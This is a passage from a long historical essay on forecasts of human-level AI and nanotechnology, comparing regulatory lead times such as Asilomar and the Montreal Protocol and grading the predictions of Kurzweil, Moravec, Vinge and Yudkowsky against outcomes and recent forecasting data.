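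He considered local strategies the most plausible. He argued that raising $100 million is hard, but much easier than bringing about a global political change. This is true, but it compares the difficulty of starting one strategy with that of completing the other. A new law would itself be a result, whereas a team with $100 million would still have to work out how to build a safe AI. If the money gave the team a 1 percent chance of success, a political campaign with a 5 percent chance might be the better choice, even if it were exhausting.

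Yudkowsky thought regulation could work for AI if the first AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and if a majority of friendly AIs could protect people from a few hostile ones. Governments could then require researchers to report their safety methods, or punish those whose AIs did harm, and a few offenders would not be disastrous. His doubts about regulation depended on how suddenly AI would become powerful as well as on how long politics takes. If AI improved gradually, early accidents would do limited damage and give voters a reason to act.

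Yudkowsky applied the same division to controlling the pace of technology. He argued that a local group can speed up a technology it wants, but slowing down a dangerous one takes a majority, and stopping one usually takes everyone. On this view, people who feared AI or nanotechnology and wanted to abandon it had picked the hardest strategy.

### Joy and relinquishment

The best-known person to make that choice was Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after they had both spoken at a conference. On 2 October 1999, he gave a short talk about his worries to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In *technology and humanity reach crossroads*, Joy said that computers in 2029 should be a million times more powerful than the personal computers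 of the time. That is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months.

Joy feared that this much computing power would make intelligent robots possible by about 2030 and speed up genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Unlike nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and large factories, these technologies might require little more than knowledge, so a small group could cause enormous harm. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. He modeled this on the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. He wanted inspections to enforce the limits, and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse dangerous work.

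Joy's timeline left thirty years to act, compared with ten at most in Yudkowsky's. Even a treaty that took as long as the one on chemical weapons could have come into force just before 2030. Joy also saw AI as one of the disasters rather than a way to escape one, so he had good reason to want a delay.

Relinquishment would be hard to achieve, judging by the biological weapons treaty that Joy used as a model. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as Boris Yeltsin admitted twenty years later. A secret AI project might be harder to find than a secret germ laboratory, because it could use ordinary computers. On 7 May 2000 the Extropians' website published a reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, which dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had studied these questions for years.

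### Limited restraint

Some of those people had already proposed limits. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, traced the idea of safety rules for self-copying machines to Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. Members of the Foresight Institute discussed regulation throughout the 1990s. Jacobstein writes in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* that nanotechnologists outlined guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. They had a detailed draft by June 2000. Its central rule was that no artificial machine should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

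The Foresight Institute wanted researchers to adopt controls voluntarily before governments imposed badly informed ones. It left open whether further controls would be necessary, since that depended partly on how well the voluntary ones worked. In a Foresight Institute press release, Merkle recommended developing nanotechnology under public oversight in democratic countries. He also wanted vigorous research to continue, partly "to pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes".

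The draft came about sixteen months after the workshop, well within Yudkowsky's deadline. But the guidelines dealt mainly with accidents and careless designs. Yudkowsky expected governments to use nanotechnology in war, and a government that wanted such weapons would have no reason to follow a voluntary code. So the guidelines could have arrived in time and still done little about the danger behind his deadline. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) was already the sixth version, and it appeared long before anyone had a machine that the guidelines would cover.

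In his 2005 book, Kurzweil adopted Foresight's rule as an example of what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which meant prohibiting particular dangerous designs rather than giving up whole fields. He thought that giving up a whole field would take a totalitarian government to enforce and would drive research underground, where responsible scientists could not develop defences. Under a narrower rule, self-copying machines might have to fetch their instructions from a secure central computer, so that an escaped machine could not reproduce. He had no similar rule for AI, arguing that a greater intelligence would always find a way round safeguards designed by a lesser one.

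Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted public regulation of AI. His dated list of writings, in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, begins with a February 2001 paper on superintelligent machines and includes a 2003 critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI. The 2006 Singularity Summit brought together the institute's supporters and critics, but he complained that the programme lacked a speaker in favour of "regulating, but not banning, AI". In 2008 he called for the public to exercise "collective, democratic control over this technology".

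Hibbard's career gives some idea of how long persuasion takes. In May 2016, fifteen years after his first paper, he welcomed a White House initiative on preparing for AI. He had not caused the initiative, and it was far from being a law. Even so, fifteen years was too long for a 2010 deadline but left time to spare before 2029. By then he had also reconciled with some of his opponents, becoming a research associate of the renamed Singularity Institute in December 2012.

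### Vinge on bans

In 1993, Vinge expected progress toward the Singularity to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

His argument is strongest against a ban in one country. If American researchers stop and Chinese researchers don't, the ban affects who builds the machine more than whether it gets built, though it may still delay it. If the leading country is five years ahead of its nearest rival, a ban there could delay the first superhuman machine by up to five years. The value of that delay depends on how people use the time and whether the rival would be more careless.

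The argument has less force against Hibbard's proposal. A country that requires safety tests can continue building AI and keep much of its lead if the tests are not too slow or expensive. Vinge would probably reply that any loss of ability matters in a close race. He did not estimate how much strict safety rules would reduce ability, so his claim is hard to weigh against the harm the rules might prevent.

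Vinge also assumed that a government terrified of a technology would still want it. That makes sense if whoever builds it first gains power over everyone else. But there is no advantage in being first if the technology is likely to kill its builder along with everyone else. Governments that believed this would have a reason to stop together, though each would also have to believe that the others believed it.

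### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Scientists and governments had responded quickly to at least one new technology, recombinant DNA. *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis, 2009) recounts that several papers in 1972 showed that researchers could cut virtually any DNA molecule. They could then join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some researchers feared that they might create new diseases by accident.

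In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science*. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked them, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that could copy itself. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976, twenty-three months after the letter.

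Several later writers saw the Asilomar conference as a model. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a study by Katja Grace, who found similarities between the worries at Asilomar and those about AI, including the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. Lewis proposed a similar conference on self-copying nanotechnology once the technology was imminent. This is a sensible use of the lead-time rule, because a measure that takes two years can wait until the danger is perhaps five years away, provided people can tell when that is.

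The DNA researchers had several advantages over anyone who wanted to restrain AI in 2000. Their field was small, and many of its leaders knew one another. Most American laboratories depended on the National Institutes of Health for money, so the agency could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. The guidelines did not legally bind private firms, but companies had barely entered the field. Genentech, one of the first, opened in April 1976. Most importantly, the scientists could say which experiments worried them, while nobody in 2000 could show that a particular AI experiment was dangerous.

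The pause was also short, and the scientists wanted to resume their work. Asking researchers to wait a few months for safer laboratories is much easier than asking them to give up a technology permanently. So although Asilomar is good evidence that rules can be made quickly, it gives little support to the idea that Joy's relinquishment could have worked.

### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

An international agreement to protect the ozone layer took longer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments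 signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years after the paper, and it came into force in January 1989. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop almost completely.

Measured from the event that started each process, these cases and the two weapons treaties have very different lead times:

| Measure | Years taken | If the process had started in 2000 |
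|---|---|---|
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA | 2 | 2002 |
| US ban on CFCs in most spray cans | 4 | 2004 |
| Treaty on biological weapons in force | 7 | 2007 |
| Montreal Protocol in force | About 15 | About 2015 |
| Treaty on chemical weapons in force | 29 | 2029 |

National regulation might have met even a 2005 deadline, and at least one treaty might have met a 2010 deadline. Every measure in the table would have been in force by 2029, though the chemical weapons treaty only just. Judged by lead times, the general claim that institutions could not act in time therefore fails for Kurzweil's date and is doubtful for Yudkowsky's.

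These are all successes, however, so Yudkowsky's warning about history books applies to them. Campaigns that failed have no date of action to list in the table. The cases show how fast institutions can act when conditions are good, and the conditions for ozone were unusually good. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate, and the companies could develop and sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Countries that gave up CFCs lost a convenient gas but did not have to fear losing a war, as a country that gave up AI might.

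Delay was also less dangerous with ozone loss than it would have been in Yudkowsky's race with nanotechnology. Ozone loss was gradual, so a treaty five years late would have allowed more skin cancer but still prevented most of the damage. The hole over Antarctica gave governments a visible warning while there was time to act. Yudkowsky expected neither a gradual disaster nor a useful warning, so in his view a treaty five years late would have been useless.

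In both cases, the count of years also starts from a published result that other scientists could check. Molina and Rowland could describe the chemical reactions, and Berg and his colleagues could describe the experiments. People worried about AI in 2000 instead had graphs of computing power and arguments about what a superintelligence might do. They would first have had to persuade other experts that there was a danger to regulate, and every lead time in the table would grow by the years that took.

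## How the dates have fared

By October 2026, most of the years that worried people in 2000 have passed. Whether the people who proposed those dates were wrong depends on what they claimed. Yudkowsky's plan set 2010 as a target for building AI and assumed money and helpers that he never got, so missing it is weak evidence about his judgement of the technology. He also forecast nanotechnology for 2010, and that forecast was wrong.

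| Claim | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky: a seed AI surpasses people | About 2008 to 2010 | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier | Has not happened |
| Moravec: a supercomputer matches the brain | About 2010 | Happened in 2005, on his brain estimate |
| Moravec: strong AI | About 2010 | Did not happen |
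| Yudkowsky: the fastest computer matches the brain | 2021 | Happened by 2018, on his brain estimate |
| Yudkowsky: the Singularity | Within about four years of 2021 | Did not happen |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity, in his sense | 2045 | Open |

The hardware forecasts did well. Yudkowsky had assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. In June 2018 the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reached 1.2 × 10¹⁷, three years earlier than he had forecast. But no machine mind had arrived by any of the forecast dates that have passed.

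The nanotechnology forecast was worse than the single year suggests. Yudkowsky had first given nanotechnology a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, but no machine of the kind Drexler proposed had been built by the end of 2020. Even a forecaster with sound 95 percent ranges should miss about one time in twenty, so this miss could be bad luck, but Yudkowsky's plan depended on this forecast more than on any other.

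Vinge's record is mixed. In March 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Nobody had created one by March 2023, though someone could argue that the means existed, since he never said how to recognise them. He committed more firmly to a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if such an intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and the early limit has held. He also said that hardware performance levelling off would be the sign that he was wrong. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in about 2005, but chipmakers put more processors on each chip and total performance kept growing.

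### The thousand-dollar machine

Moravec's later forecast and Kurzweil's both concerned cheap computers, which are harder to judge than supercomputers. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a $999 graphics card released in January 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ calculations per second at ordinary (32-bit) precision. Moravec started from 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second in 1998. The increase amounts to 16.8 doublings in 27 years, or one about every 19 months. The comparison is rough, because a graphics card is fast only at work that can be split into many parallel pieces, and it needs the rest of a computer to run.

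At that pace, $1,000 will buy Moravec's 10¹⁴ in about 2026. He had predicted this would happen before 2030, so he was right by his own measure. He was also right to distrust the one-year doubling time of the late 1990s. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ by 2025, or by about 2020 with specialised chips and borrowed computing time. The card falls short of 10¹⁶ by a factor of nearly 180. Nvidia claims up to 1.8 × 10¹⁵ with the very coarse 4-bit arithmetic that some neural networks can use, but that is still less than a fifth of what Kurzweil expected. His date for AI has not yet passed, but the hardware he expected before then is already late.

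### Von Foerster's doomsday

A famous population forecast failed even though its formula fit the past closely. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve gives the population in any year as 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. (The exact version raises the number of years to the power 0.99, which changes little.) For 1960 it gives about 2.8 billion people, when there were about 3 billion. Its typical error over the two thousand years was 7 percent.

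Ordinary exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but on this curve each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, as in Yudkowsky's shrinking intervals, so the population becomes infinite on a definite day. The three engineers put that day at Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. They expected growth to speed up because people can communicate and cooperate, which might let a larger population develop better technology and support still faster growth. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns applies much the same idea to machines.

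Doomsday is now five weeks away. For early October 2026 the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, and the world has a little over 8 billion. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity and wanted to draw attention to population growth. (The date was also his birthday.)

World population stayed close to the curve for a long time. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the 1994 population was slightly above it. *End of the world in 2026?* plots newer figures, which diverge from the curve around 2000. The problem was visible much sooner in the growth rate. The formula required growth of about 3 percent a year by 1994, but actual growth had peaked at about 2 percent in the late 1960s and then fallen to about 1.5 percent because families were having fewer children. The total stayed close to the curve for a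 few more years only because earlier growth had been faster than the formula required. For any trend of this kind, a change in the doubling time gives an earlier warning than a gap between the curve and the latest total.

### Ninety-five predictions

The dates in the table come from a few well-known people. A broader sample comes from a literature search paid for by the Singularity Institute, in which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year to compare them. Armstrong took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if the forecaster gave it a 50 percent probability. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" described a range or an end date.

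The predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Excluding the few dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years. The one clear pattern was that more than a third of the predictions, 34 of 95, gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these clustered at the same distance ahead as those still open.

Several of the dates in this history fit the pattern of placing AI roughly twenty years away. Moravec's 2010 was 22 years ahead when he published it, Yudkowsky's 2021 was 25 years ahead in 1996, and the midpoint of Vinge's window was 24 years ahead. Forecasters may favor this distance because AI twenty years away is near enough to matter but too far away for anyone to check the prediction soon. This is only a guess about their motives, and an honest calculation can produce the same number.

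The way the dates changed over time is more telling. If forecasters had been tracking a real event, the years remaining should have shrunk as time passed. But in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection, predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far into the future. As a group, forecasters kept moving the date back. Kurzweil kept his date of 2029, which was thirty years away in 1999 and is three years away now. He may still be wrong, but other people can check his prediction because the date has stayed fixed.

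Armstrong and Sotala offered an explanation for the poor record that also fits the split between forecasts of hardware and forecasts of minds. They distinguished grind, steady work that more money and people can complete, from insight, which takes new ideas. People can predict grind fairly well, and Armstrong and Sotala thought Moore's law might be the best example because it averages the efforts of thousands of engineers. Insight is much harder to predict. For example, nobody can say when mathematicians will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is clearly stated but has been an open problem since 1859. Forecasters who read a date for AI off a computing trend assume that grind is enough, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many never defended the assumption.

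They also pointed to research on when experts have good judgement, which found that quick feedback matters a great deal. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years may get only one result, after retiring.

### Experts and everyone else

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts did no better than amateurs. They counted 62 predictions by experts and 33 by others, and the two sets looked almost the same, with 34 percent of the experts' dates and 39 percent of the others' falling 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

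This finding came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for experts. It had a column for how each person had reached a prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which roughly meant trusting an expert's intuition without further argument. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts. As a result Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. The two authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again into four groups:

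| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but people trying to build general AI clearly expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have understood the problem better. People also probably join such a project because they already expect it to succeed in their working lives. A reader of *AI timeline predictions*, the post in which Armstrong first described the data, suggested that someone who thinks AI is near has more reason to say so in public. If so, collected predictions will skew early even if each person is sincere. The Singularity Institute's founders had learned their dates mainly from futurists and from people who wanted to build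 general AI, the two groups in Armstrong's table that expected it soonest.

### Dating one's own rescue

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, suspected a more personal bias. In 2007 he proposed that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive in the last years in which it could still save them. He called this the "Maes-Garreau law", after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly listed people who publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers, and compared their dates with the years they would turn seventy. The years matched for each of them, but nobody kept the data.

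Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they collected. Of these, 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In an earlier count, 6 of 37 did. When predictions are spread over many decades, some will fall in an eleven-year window by chance, so this is poor support for the law.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested Kelly's law by comparing people's ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. Older people have fewer years left, so under the law they should predict shorter waits, producing a strong negative correlation between age and predicted waiting time. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

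Both tests concern human-level AI, which doesn't by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts thought the law might still hold for uploading or the Singularity. The five-year window is also a strict test of wishful thinking, because someone who hopes to be saved should be happy with any date before their death, not just the last possible one. Kelly's own small search supported only the weaker claim that many people expect AI within their lifetimes. Kurzweil would be 97 at his own date for the Singularity, and he could have picked an earlier one if he were choosing dates to suit his survival.

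### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's predictions are unusually easy to check because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists dozens for 2009 and dozens more for 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent, the figure his admirers usually quote. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported an earlier count in which he put 102 of 108 predictions, or 94 percent, in those two groups.

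Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them, each in a random order. The volunteers could count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. In their 531 assessments, they rated 27 percent true, 15 percent weakly true, 14 percent weakly false and 32 percent false, and could not classify 11 percent. A second group, working under looser conditions, was harsher, rating 57 percent false or weakly false.

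Much of the gap between 86 percent and 42 percent comes from how generously the reader interprets the predictions. Kurzweil had written that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and in 2010 he counted telephones in shirt pockets and music players clipped to sleeves as examples. He had also written that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He called some predictions essentially correct because they were only a few years early, and said he had meant decades rather than exact years. Although these readings are not absurd, someone planning a business in 1999 would hardly have understood "embedded in clothing" to mean a telephone in a pocket.

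The volunteers' method is also biased toward marking predictions false. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a post about the results, pointed out that a volunteer who misunderstands a prediction will usually mark it false, because most random statements about the future are false. The true score may therefore be somewhat higher than 42 percent.

Armstrong and his co-authors thought 42 percent was impressive for specific claims made ten years ahead, and credited Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing. They were much less impressed by his grading of his own predictions, which suggested that he learned little from his errors, and they recommended paying more attention to his model than to Kurzweil himself.

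Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements from Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 percent were judged true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, with the rest undecided. Kurzweil had predicted that telephone calls would include three-dimensional images so realistic that people might think the caller was in the room, and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. All the volunteers who graded these two predictions marked them false.

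Kurzweil's score fell from 42 percent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 percent for those twenty years ahead. Some fall was likely, because uncertainty grows with distance. But his errors also tended to predict progress that was too fast, as one would expect if he overestimated how quickly exponential growth in computing turns into products that people use. His date for human-level AI, set thirty years ahead in the same book, also depends on how quickly growth in computing becomes usable technology.

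### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

No one has graded all of Yudkowsky's predictions in this way. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel listed only what he saw as failures. By then, Yudkowsky had begun saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought a fair number of people were more frightened than they needed to be, perhaps partly because they deferred too much to well-known figures like Yudkowsky. He worried most about newcomers, who might be especially inclined to defer.

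Besides nanotechnology, Garfinkel cited a 2001 statement that the institute's small team would bring an AI to "transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The institute also began a programming language for this purpose, Flare, and promised in its documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky was recruiting a handful of brilliant programmers to build AI from a theory he had not yet published.

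The most obvious objection to using Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast as an example is that he made it at about twenty and later disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Few people would want to be judged by what they believed at that age. Garfinkel conceded that the example might be unfair but kept it because Yudkowsky had already thought a great deal about the subject, the forecast, like his current one, was an extreme view about a new technology, and Garfinkel did not consider twenty especially young.

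The reply works for nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky was 28 or 29 when he debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. In that debate he described a small team in a basement that finds a few deep insights and, without needing much computing power, writes an AI that can reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that the economy might then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating the need for computation and for "content", meaning knowledge or data. Garfinkel judged that the following decade of AI research fit Hanson's view better, since the leading systems used enormous amounts of both.

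Moravec and Kurzweil expected too much from hardware, but Yudkowsky in 2008 expected too little. He had once trusted computing trends too much himself, and someone who discounted all his views for that reason would have missed that he later made the opposite mistake.

Garfinkel's list cannot show how often Yudkowsky is wrong, because it leaves out the times he was right. Garfinkel acknowledged this in the post and expected that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 do have a percentage score, though a debatable one, because nine volunteers graded the full set. After readers responded, Garfinkel added links to his reflections on what he had got right and wrong in the post, and to a clarification of one of his technical examples by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. His main conclusion was modest enough to hold despite some corrections. He argued that, on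 the risk from AI, people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to any other intelligent person who has thought about it at length.

### Where 2029 stands

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029, which he repeated in 2024, has a little over three years left. Whether it comes true depends heavily on the test. Kurzweil used the Turing test, and a machine has already passed some versions of it. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average questioner 30 percent of the time after five minutes of conversation.

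Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a Turing test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. A program indistinguishable from a person would score 50 percent, so judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the people it was compared with. GPT-4o, without the persona, scored 21 percent, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The persona evidently mattered a great deal, and a short chat seems to test the imitation of a casual human style more than intelligence.

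In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil $20,000, to go to charity, that no machine would pass a harder version of the Turing test by 2029. Kapor argued that much of what people know comes from having a body and emotions, so close questioning would expose a machine. Under the rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and be ranked at least as human as two of the three people. Jones and Bergen's result doesn't settle the bet, because a determined judge has more time to set traps in a two-hour interview than in their five-minute one.

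Even that test measures imitation. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, uses a more direct measure. It times people doing the tasks, then finds the task length at which a given system succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent systems by up to a fifth. In May it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot measure reliably beyond that.

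The length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and his colleagues used a doubling time of about four months. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes seven doublings. Starting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, the length would reach 2,000 hours in late 2027 at the fastest rate, in mid-2028 at four months per doubling, and at the end of 2029 at the slowest rate.

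The calculation makes 2029 look reasonable, but like Moravec's, it depends on the doublings continuing, and METR can no longer measure well enough to tell whether they are. METR's tasks are also mostly software work with a clear right answer, and its measure requires success only half the time, far below what an employer expects from a person. A system could reach 2,000 hours on this scale and still fall short of human level across the full range of intellectual work.

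Current forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they describe different things. The forecasting website Metaculus asks about two kinds of AI. A "weakly general" system must pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of language understanding, and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" must survive a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute set the hardest standard for mental work in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

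| Who | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | AI passes a strong Turing test | 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI, including some robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | Better than 90 percent of professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

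The last two dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert gave an 80 percent chance. The institute has also warned, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is therefore close to the middle estimate for a system that passes a handful of tests, but about two decades earlier than the experts' estimate for a system that can do nearly every office job. In 1999, many AI researchers would have thought 2029 absurdly early for either system.

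Kokotajlo wrote in April that his group tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. Frequent updates make a forecast more accurate at any given moment, but they also make it harder to hold its author accountable later.

### A right year for the wrong reasons

If machines do reach human level around 2029, some people will say that Moravec and Kurzweil's method worked, and they will have a good case. Moravec claimed that computing power sets the pace of AI. Since about 2012, most progress has come from neural networks that learn from examples, and these have generally improved as researchers trained them with more computation and data. Allen argued in 2011 that human-level software would probably require a deep scientific understanding of the brain, but language models now do much of what he thought would be out of reach without that understanding. Legg expected in 2001 that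 growing computation and data would reward anyone who found algorithms to exploit them, which describes what happened fairly well.

The argument against Kurzweil's method is that its intermediate steps were wrong. He arrived at 2029 by predicting that a $1,000 machine would match the brain by about 2020, then adding about ten years for software. By his own estimate of the brain's computing power, no such machine existed in 2020 or exists now. He expected much of the software to come from increasingly detailed brain scans, but engineers got it by training networks on text that people had written. If AI still arrives on schedule, it will be because these errors cancelled out, and that would not show that the method will work for his 2045 prediction.

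Luck is also hard to rule out. With 95 predictions scattered over a century, a few will land near the right year whatever the reasoning behind them. This objection is weaker for Kurzweil than for an obscure forecaster discovered afterwards, because he was already the best-known person with a date before the outcome was known.

A deeper problem is that the method tracked the price of computation, and falling prices explain less than half of the growth in computation used to train AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the largest models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 19 months, it buys only about 1.5 times as much each year. Most of the remaining growth came from companies spending more and running their machines for longer. Moravec had assumed that nobody would devote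 a $20 million machine to imitating one person. But a company can train a model once and let millions of people use copies of it, so a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars can pay for itself. In 2005, Kurzweil could not have predicted from a graph of computation per dollar how much companies would be willing to spend.

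## Planning when the date is uncertain and can be moved

Planners who don't know what year human-level AI will arrive still have to decide what to start now. They can assign probabilities to many years instead of picking one. They can also treat the date as movable, because people build AI and can choose to build it later or to finish something else first. By 2012, the institute that Yudkowsky had founded with a deadline of 2010 had taken up both ideas.

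### Separating the danger from the dates

Giving up the single date was easier once Yudkowsky had pulled the danger of AI apart from the graphs that supplied the years. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk about the Singularity into three claims, each with a moderate and a strong form:

- Accelerating change: technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster. In the strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive.
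- The event horizon: minds smarter than people will make the future far stranger than new gadgets could. In the strong form, nobody can predict anything about that future.
- The intelligence explosion: minds that can improve intelligence will improve themselves, and then do it again. In the strong form, the climb to superintelligence is extremely fast.

The LessWrong wiki attributes these views to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. Yudkowsky sided with Good, and thought the moderate forms of the three views supported one another but the strong forms conflicted. Kurzweil's date of 2045, for example, comes from extending a curve well past the point at which machines take over research from people. If Vinge is right, nobody can forecast that far, and if Good is right, progress will no longer follow the curve by then.

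Of the three, only accelerating change supplies a date. A machine that improves itself and has the wrong goals would be as dangerous in 2130 as in 2030, so a failed forecast by Moravec or Kurzweil is not evidence against Good's argument. But without the trend, the argument loses its urgency, because someone who expects an intelligence explosion in some unknown century needs another reason to work on it this year.

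### From a year to a curve

The Singularity Institute built a web application, The Uncertain Future, for people who did not want to pick a single year. It developed most of the application in the summer of 2008 and announced its release on 12 December 2009. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented it at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain, in a paper titled *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. Users estimated one piece of the problem at a time, and the program combined their answers into a curve of possible dates. They could compare their views with sample projections by experts in semiconductors, neuroscience, biotechnology and global security.

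The Uncertain Future's front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, objects to futurism that tells one specific story. It jokes that nobody can know that John Smith will invent the crucial widget in September 2038.

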